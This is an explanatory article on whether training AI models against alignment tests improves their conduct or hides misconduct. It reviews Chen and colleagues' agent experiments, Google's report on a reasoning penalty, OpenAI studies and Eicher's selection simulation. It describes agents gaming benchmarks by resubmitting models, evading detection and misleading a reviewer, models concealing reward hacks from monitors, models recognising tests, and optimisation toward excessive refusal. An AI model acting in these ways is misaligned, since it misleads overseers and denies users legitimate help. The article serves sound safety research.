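| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
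| Social bias | Lets a person's group determine what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

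The gains carried over to other tests. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also improved behavior in almost all the Petri audits, in which another model invents the scenarios. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The Petri audits are stronger evidence than the hidden benchmark, because the researchers had used the benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

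The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

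| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement in the audits came in the lower half of the leaderboard. Above the middle, large gains on the benchmarks came with little or no further improvement in the audits, consistent with the two beginning to measure different things. Four methods per failure are too few to rule out slow continued improvement, and Chen and colleagues treat the question as open. One method at the bottom of the leaderboard slightly raised the benchmark score but made the model more deceptive in the audit than it was without training.

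### Why one benchmark was not enough

The results were much worse when the agents had only one benchmark to optimize for. For prompt injection, a team closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark used for scoring. On the two other benchmarks, its best method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team scored on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap in one team, 24% in another and 79% in the third. On tests that didn't count towards a team's score, the team's winning method changed the results by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

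With a single benchmark, the agents could also score higher by making the model refuse more requests. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those they accepted. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless prompts, below the minimum of 58%.

Excessive refusal remained a problem even when agents optimised all the safety goals together. In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of misconduct, using Petri itself to score their methods. The best acceptable method scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 and was safer on nine of the ten measures, but it failed the refusal check, as did every method that scored between the two. A company that looked only at the safety score would have chosen a model that refused legitimate requests more often.

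### Costs that the checks could miss

Instruction-following got worse for all ten methods in the main experiment. On five failures, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. All the methods still passed the capability check, because a test of 200 prompts could rule out only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points.

None of these losses is conclusive by itself, but the pattern is hard to attribute to luck. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The results weren't fully independent, since Chen and colleagues used the same prompts every time and some runs started from the same model. Still, the loss was probably real, and it could build up over several generations. If a company's models lost 8 points in each of five rounds, and the company compared each model only with the one before, the models could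 lose 40 points in total without the check ever detecting a loss.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor searched the records of their work for suspicious conduct, and a second review confirmed 39 cases among the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it imitated the benchmark's format in its training data while trying to avoid detection, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one kind. Only one attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the researchers reported.

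Chen and colleagues caution that these agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. An agent optimizing harder for its score might manipulate the evaluation or report only its best runs. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Rare or unknown failures have no benchmark to optimize against. Some failures may appear only after days of work, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer than 30 minutes.

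### When training hides the behaviour

Training can do the most damage to an indicator when it targets the evidence that monitors rely on, such as models' written reasoning, which companies search for signs of misconduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The accident illustrates why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, a policy explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

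*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's main results. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

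If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The hacks that the model didn't mention would have increased about fourfold, from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking terms fell much more, by 61%, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it did mention. Anyone who tracked only the terms would have reported that drop as an improvement, even though the problem was getting worse.

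Some models may be able to hide their reasoning even without a penalty like this one. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist. It is less reassuring when a monitor finds nothing if the model can leave more out of its reasoning.

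Training may also teach a model to recognise tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, trained models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions became rarer in tests, but the models also showed more awareness of being tested, so the lower rate may overstate the improvement.

The formula *m* = *r* × (1 − *q*) relates measured misbehaviour (*m*) to the true rate (*r*) and the share of tests that a model recognises (*q*). In an invented example, measured covert actions fall from 10% to 1% while recognition rises from 20% to 60%. The true rate then falls from 12.5% to 2.5%, which is a fivefold reduction rather than the tenfold one measured. If recognition had risen to 92% instead, the true rate would not have changed.

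### Rewarding good conduct in realistic situations

A later OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained models on a much wider range of conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues had a language model write conversations that each tested one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of 12 fields. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a user wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change and plainly states the risk that remains.

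The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing power. The model trained partly on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety and benefit, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

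A stricter experiment added only conversations about health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of deception and coding, so it had learned something more general than how to answer medical questions. On programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, which is still poor.

The reward mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward.

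Greater caution explains only part of the gain. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. On questions that both models answered, the new model still did better in 19 of 20 evaluations. It also matched or beat the comparison model on tests of science, mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

To check whether the model had only learned to recognise tests, the researchers looked separately at 16 evaluations based on real user data. The new model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. Since the average gain across all the evaluations was 9.1 points, the gain on the other 37 was about 11.5, roughly three times as much. Test recognition could explain some of this difference, but the two groups of evaluations may also measure different things. A smaller gain on real data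 is still better evidence than a larger one on prompts that might look artificial.

There are also reasons to doubt that one kind of training will improve every part of alignment. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between alignment evaluations was about 0.11. The main shared factor explained 28% of the variation in scores, compared with 71% for the capability benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' study of "safetywashing". This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tests. With correlations this low, a model that does well on 44 alignment evaluations could easily have a serious weakness in something they didn't cover.

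The improvements also seemed to last. After further training on bad medical advice, the new model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. Here, though, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced the same resistance.

### Selection over many generations

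Even a company that never trains on a test may repeatedly build new models from the ones that scored best. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates this process using an approach from evolutionary biology. Each simulated model has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a signal, which affects the model's score on an alignment test, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does. Deceptive beliefs raise the score but do harm, and models with higher scores are used to produce more new models.

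If signal and value are normally distributed around zero with a correlation of ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

With no correlation, 25% of all beliefs are harmful but have a positive signal, and with a correlation of 0.8 the share is still about 10%. Half of all beliefs have a positive signal, so even at 0.8, about one in five of the beliefs the test rewards would be harmful.

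In Eicher's simplest simulations, new models were exact copies of their parents, and stronger selection mostly made the population settle faster, with little effect on true value. Adding random changes between generations produced new variants to select from. Under strong selection, these changes raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value remained slightly below zero. The two setups resemble picking from existing models and hill-climbing, respectively, though a developer's changes are deliberate rather than random.

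In the most alarming result, beliefs came from three groups and the deceptive group supplied only 10% of them, yet deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% of the final population. Part of this apparent threefold increase was present before selection began, because the final figure counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, and some of those would come from the neutral group.

Eicher also tried several remedies. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own and lowered the population's true value. Making the test gradually better at detecting true value reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Combining both measures with random changes between generations worked best, reducing the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 percentage points and raising true value without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear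 whether all three were necessary. The simulated beliefs are independent and have fixed values, so the model is better for showing how selection can go wrong than for predicting how often it will.

### Which conditions separate good outcomes from bad

The experiments with real models suggest four conditions under which training on alignment tests is more likely to improve conduct than to hide misconduct:

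| Condition | Result when it held | Result when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The training goal covers varied situations | Gains on hidden benchmarks and in new fields | Little or no gain beyond a single benchmark |
| Easy ways to raise the score count as failures | The agents' chosen methods kept refusals within limits | The highest scores went to models that refused too much |
| Training leaves the monitors' evidence alone | The model mentioned its hacks as often as before | Unmentioned hacks became a larger share |
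| The final check resembles real use and played no part in training or selection | Smaller but broad gains on real user data | Better scores might reflect awareness of the test |

These conditions don't guarantee a good result, and some have stronger evidence than others. The single-benchmark experiments directly varied what the agents optimised, and Google had a comparison run. The evidence for the last condition is weaker, because the smaller gains in OpenAI's study on real user data could also come from differences in what the evaluations measured.

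Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to how companies may soon use these methods. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic usually gives. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, gave the model an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

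This experiment met the first two conditions, since the audit covered ten kinds of failure and the researchers rejected methods that caused too many refusals. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably more aware of being tested. But the 65% is a Petri score, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve Petri scores. The figure is also the best of more than 50 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. A new audit with different scenarios and a different judge would compare the new model with the released one more fairly, especially if Anthropic used the results only to decide whether to release the new model, not to improve it.
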